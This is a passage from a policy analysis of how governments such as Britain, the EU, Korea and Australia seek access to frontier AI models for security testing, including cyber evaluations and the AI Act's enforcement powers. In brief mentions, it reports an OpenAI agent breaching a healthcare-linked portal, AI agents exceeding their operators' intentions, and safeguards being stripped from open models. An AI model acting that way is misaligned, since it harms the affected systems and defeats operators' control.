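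Kim also worried more broadly that tighter American and Chinese controls would together put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. Singapore's leaders voiced related concerns that autumn. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global body to govern AI, and Senior Minister K. Shanmugam wanted developers to report AI-related cyber incidents promptly. Koh records that Sellitto responded by committing to share such information as quickly as Anthropic responsibly can, which leaves the timing to the company.

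### Testing models that anyone can download

No developer or government can switch off a model that an institute has already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other advantages: an institute can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot change it halfway through a series of tests.

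Such tests can also be cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Safeguards barely hindered the testing; DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers tried again.

There is also a good security argument for this work, because criminals can download these models too and remove whatever safeguards they have. A ministry that wants to know what an ordinary attacker could do next month may learn more from GLM-5.2 than from a closed model whose developer watches for misuse and bans offenders.

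Open models are a poor guide to the leading closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was about as good as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only about as good as the previous November's Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025, so an institute might be tempted to estimate a closed model's abilities by testing an open one and adding a few months' progress.

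Extrapolating from the best open models would have failed in April 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and an institute using this method would have had no reason to expect a model that could take over a whole simulated company network. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

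AISI and CAISI tested the next strong open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Relying on open models also replaces one dependence with another. The strongest open models in these tests are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing the weights of new models, by choice or on the Chinese government's orders. Institutes would keep the models they had, but those would soon be out of date.

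### Building models at home

A country can try to end its dependence by developing its own models. In April 2026 two Korean companies, RaonSecure and Upstage, agreed to develop a Korean security language model. The Asia Business Daily describes two parts: an "AI red team" that plans and carries out simulated attacks, and a guardrail that detects attacks on AI systems as they happen. With such a model, Korean defenders could look for flaws without asking Anthropic and keep their findings in Korea.

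It may not be good enough. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months. If that is right, Korean defenders may soon have several alternatives, though Anthropic also assumed that attackers would have them.

Another advantage of a strong domestic model for the Korean AI institute would be that no foreign government would have a say in early tests. The institute is not known to have tested a Korean model before release. Doing so would at least give its staff practice working with unfinished checkpoints and with developers' engineers, which they would need if OpenAI or Anthropic ever gave them a model early.

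More money for the institute has so far changed less than its director hoped. In October 2025, Kim planned to use a sharply increased 2026 budget to expand testing and work more closely with groups such as the American company Scale AI (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Eleven months later, the institute had six technical evaluators. A bigger team could test more models, and test them better, but it would still have to wait until they went on sale. Even a good national model would not help the institute learn what OpenAI or Anthropic was about to release.

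## Can a government that does not host the developers compel access by law?

A government that hosts no frontier developer can compel access by law to models sold in its market. But such a law rarely gives the government access to a model before its first release, and an order from the American government can make it ineffective. The European Union is the only member of the network with such a law, which it gained the power to enforce in August 2026. Britain has no equivalent, and its politicians disagree about whether passing one would secure AISI's access or end it.

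### Authority over a company and control of a market

A host government has authority over the company itself. With the right statute, it can order the company to hand over a model or forbid it to share one, and prosecute executives who disobey, even if the company sells nothing in the country. A government that controls only access to its market can set conditions for selling there, fine companies that break them and, as a last resort, ban the product, but a company can escape these conditions by leaving the market.

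How much access a government can demand as a condition of sale depends on how much its market is worth to the developer. Suppose a developer earns 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU and 4 per cent in Britain, and both demand two weeks' access to every new model before it goes on sale. The developer might accept the delay and the risk of leaks for the EU but not for Britain. It would have another reason to refuse Britain if it expected ten more countries to copy the British rule.

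Timing is a bigger problem. Britain could forbid a company to sell a model to British customers until AISI had tested it, but it could not stop the company from launching the model in the United States first. AISI would then get access only after the American release, too late to warn a hospital in Leeds about hackers, who can use the model from anywhere.

According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), an Australian parliamentary inquiry recommended in October 2026 that security agencies get early access to new models in return for letting companies train them in Australia. This condition would apply to training instead of sales. An OpenAI agent had breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system in June, and the public did not learn of it until September. A company that trains models in Australia has staff or equipment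 there, so the government would have some of a host country's authority over it. But a company could avoid the condition by training its models elsewhere. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, which is a much smaller concession than early access.

### The AI Act's two powers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline.

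Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can do this if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, especially after the Commission's panel of independent scientists has raised an alert. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. On paper, this could give the AI Office deeper access than the American and British institutes needed for their joint tests in 2024.

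The Act's fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover also apply to a developer that fails to make a model available for evaluation, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. In California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest fine under the state's frontier AI law is $1 million per violation, and the law does not explicitly forbid a company to release a model that could cause a catastrophe.

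The EU AI Act's duties for developers of new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Office therefore could not yet punish a company for ignoring those duties.

Even now, the two powers do not amount to a right to test models before release. They mainly concern models on the European market, and the Act exempts most research, testing and development before a model gets there. The Commission may hear about a model earlier, because the developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that training will take more than 10^25 calculations. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must also assess a model's systemic risks before placing it on the market. But neither the notification nor the assessment lets the AI Office check how the model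 behaves.

### A model that never reaches the European market

The Act is weakest when a developer keeps its most dangerous model out of Europe, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos Preview in April. Whether the AI Office could demand access to such a model depends on who has it and how they use it.

If only American companies have the model, the developer has probably not placed it on the European market, and Articles 91 and 92 do not apply. If a bank in Frankfurt joins the preview, the AI Office has a better case that they do, because under the Act a model supplied in the course of business is on the market even if it is free. The developer could reply that the preview is still research. The law firm CMS thought Anthropic could probably use the Act's exemption for research and testing. That exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but CMS doubted that the Glasswing programme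 was such a test. This is debatable, since the participants were looking for flaws in software that people already used.

The hardest case is a model that no European can use but that someone abroad uses to break into European computers. The Act also covers AI systems outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". CMS thought it unclear whether hacking a European system would bring the model under the Act. Even if it did, the clause covers AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas Article 92 covers the models inside them. The AI Office would be relying on an untested reading of the law against a company with few European sales to lose.

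The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk without having evaluated it. CMS thought this would probably achieve little in the case of Mythos and expected the EU to be cautious. Designation places extra duties on the developer, but it would not make a model that is not available in the EU easier to obtain.

Anthropic weakened its own position when it put Fable 5 on general sale in June. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, the AI Office could argue that the model is on the European market and that a proper evaluation of systemic risk requires a version without the extra safeguards. The AI Office would then have access to something close to Mythos 5, even if Anthropic never sold a product of that name in Europe. The argument works only after launch, and it would not have worked for Mythos Preview, which had no publicly available counterpart.

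### The Commission's promise about Mythos

The Commission's promise in May 2026 that it would obtain Mythos "if needed" depended on these enforcement powers. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, was more careful. LaCasse reports that she told members of the European Parliament that, to operate in the EU, Anthropic would be subject to her office's jurisdiction from 2 August. She hoped that Anthropic, which had signed the Code of Practice, would have followed it by the time of any public release of Mythos. Some officials in the office doubted that it had enough authority within the EU to handle a major crisis.

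ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, a month after the new powers took effect, but they probably did not produce that access. Anthropic had offered it before the June directive, and ENISA does not enforce the AI Act against developers. The prospect of enforcement may still have encouraged Anthropic to make the offer, since a company has reason to stay on good terms with its future regulator. Commercial interest or the Commission's public complaints could explain the offer equally well.

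It is unclear whether the AI Office has used either power since August. A request for documents could remain confidential for months. The Act also lets the office talk informally with a developer before making a formal demand, and a developer that expects to lose might hand over a model at that stage. The powers could therefore have an effect even if the office has never formally used them.

### The power Britain lacks

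The British government has long preferred voluntary testing. Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This approach suits a bank's lending software, which a financial regulator can examine, but it does not give anyone the right to see a new general-purpose model before launch.

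Pressure for a law grew in 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament about several incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law on testing before release, eWeek reported.

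The most detailed case for new powers comes from a cross-party committee of MPs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety, including a "lack of statutory powers for model access". Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The most capable models are advancing faster than Britain's ability to manage their risks.
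2. A government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks the country accepts.
3. It cannot decide well without independent knowledge of what new models can do.
4. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release.

The committee therefore wants the state to have a legal power to obtain models. It leaves the third step partly implicit, saying only that research should inform the government's decisions. The fourth step is hard to dispute after September 2026, when AISI missed at least two of Anthropic's models.

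Besides access, the committee wants independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to restrict or halt the release of a model. Without that power, AISI could find that a model helps people make biological weapons and be unable to stop the company from launching it. But a body that can stop a launch is a regulator, and developers have been wary of showing unreleased models to regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes putting the new powers in a separate body. AISI could then remain a technical partner, though companies might still worry about what it passed on to the regulator.

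The committee's case is weakest on whether Britain could enforce such a power. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This again relies on control of market access, so it could guarantee tests before a British launch but not before an American one. The committee is also seeking evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

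The UK government has already proposed some legal powers, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Detailed regulations and consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026) describes much broader powers in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and penalise those that refused. If a power station used a developer's model, for example, the law could treat the developer as one of the power station's critical suppliers.

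Even on Smith's account, the power would apply only if a British customer already used the model or something built on it. The power would help AISI investigate an incident but would not give it a general right to test unreleased models. A month after the amendment, the committee still listed the lack of such a right as a gap.

### Reynolds's objection

On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty to submit frontier models to independent testing before release. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain passed a law and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that he cited the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China.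 The argument has four steps:

1. Foreign companies build almost all of the most capable models.
2. Britain can bind those companies only by setting conditions on what they do in Britain.
3. If Britain set such conditions alone, the companies might withhold their models.
4. Losing the models would harm Britain more than compulsory testing would help it.

The first two steps are largely right, and the committee accepts the first. Google DeepMind is an exception to both, because its headquarters and many of its staff are in London.

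The third step combines two different risks, that British businesses lose the finished products and that AISI loses early access to unreleased ones. Reynolds seems to have meant mainly the products. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could lead to AISI losing early access to American tools. A company could withdraw that access while still selling everything in Britain, unless the law made testing a condition of sale.

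The best evidence on the third step comes from the EU, which passed a stricter law than any Britain has adopted. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith presents these figures as a warning about regulation, but they also suggest that its effect on releases is modest, since the difference between the EU and Britain is about four releases in 100. The AI Act may not explain all of that difference, because the EU also has its own data protection and competition rules. Companies also delayed or withheld releases in Britain when it had no frontier AI law.

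However, developers have stronger reasons to tolerate rules in the EU, which is a much larger market than Britain. A company that accepts the AI Act to reach 450 million people may not accept a separate British law to reach fewer than 70 million. Britain could reduce this risk by copying the EU's requirements or recognising other governments' tests, so that companies could satisfy several governments with one set of tests. But this would give AISI less freedom to choose its own tests.

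The fourth step depends partly on how secure Britain's access is without a law. In July 2026, before the White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI, a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that recent American restrictions prompted the warning. Britain had passed no frontier AI law before either the June directive or the September request, so avoiding a law does not protect its access. Reynolds could fairly reply that a law might still make that access less secure.

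A compulsory test could also be worse than a voluntary one. Under the present system, a helpful company may remove safeguards, supply unreleased tools and answer AISI's questions. If the law required only two weeks of access, the company's lawyers might advise it to provide no more than that. AISI would gain most from developers that already refuse to cooperate, but it could lose some help from those that cooperate willingly. A carefully written law could specify the model version, minimum testing time and technical support, but it would be harder to persuade companies to accept it.

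Reynolds makes a good case against a hasty law that Britain could not enforce. But he has not shown that any British law would end Britain's access, and the European figures suggest that a moderate one probably would not. The risk to AISI's informal cooperation with developers is more serious than the risk of losing the products altogether.

Britain could also seek bargaining power without legislation. According to a transcript published by the UK Parliament, Narayan told a parliamentary committee that Britain was best placed to "build leverage in the stack", meaning in some of the layers of technology AI depends on, rather than try to build everything at home. The chair then pointed out that Britain would still rely on the United States for some frontier technology, and that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to advanced models. If American developers needed a British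 component or service, Britain could bargain for access without a testing law, but building that kind of leverage would take years.

### When Washington forbids the company to comply

A legal right to test a model would help a government most when a company is reluctant to give access, and least when the United States has formally banned all foreign use. The American restrictions of 2026 included both a formal order and an informal request, and a British or European law would have affected each differently.

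| American position | What a British or European right to test would add |
|---|---|
| No objection, but the developer is reluctant | The developer has to provide the model, accept a penalty or leave the market |
| Informal request to withhold models from foreign institutes | The developer has a legal reason to refuse the request |
| Formal order against foreign testing, with foreign sales still allowed | The developer has to break one country's law or stop selling in the other |
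| Formal order against all foreign use | Very little, because the developer has already lost its foreign sales |

The September request fits the second row, because the White House published no order that bound the developers. No British law required access, so a company could comply with the request without breaking any rule. If British law had required a test before sale, the company could have told the White House that complying would mean losing British customers. It might still have complied despite that loss, especially if it was already in dispute with the American government.

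As far as public reports show, no government is in the third row yet. The EU would be in a stronger position there than Britain, because losing European sales would hurt a developer more than losing British sales and give it a stronger reason to lobby Washington for an exemption. But if the developer obeyed Washington, the EU would have to either ban a useful product, which would hurt European users, or let the company ignore EU law.

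The June directive belongs in the fourth row. As quoted by RUSI, it banned access by any foreign national, which on its face included European officials with a legal right to test the model. The threat of a European fine would have been a weak reason to grant access anyway, since people who deliberately break American export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Europe has had little success in similar conflicts. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway. An AI developer based in San Francisco would be even more likely than Total, which is based in Paris, to put American law ahead of European law.

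The Commission may be able to get partly around such an order. Article 92 lets it appoint outside experts, so it could in principle ask Americans to test a model that foreign nationals may not use. This would not have helped in June, when Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. In a narrower dispute, the AI Office might get some results this way if the order also let the experts send their findings to Brussels.

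Britain would have its best chance of compelling access in a conflict over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If the September request covered that company, as the Telegraph's list of developers suggests, a British testing law could have required it to give AISI its model. American law would still have governed its parent, Google, which could have moved the work to California. But Britain could have used its authority over DeepMind's London staff and offices, as well as its control of British sales.
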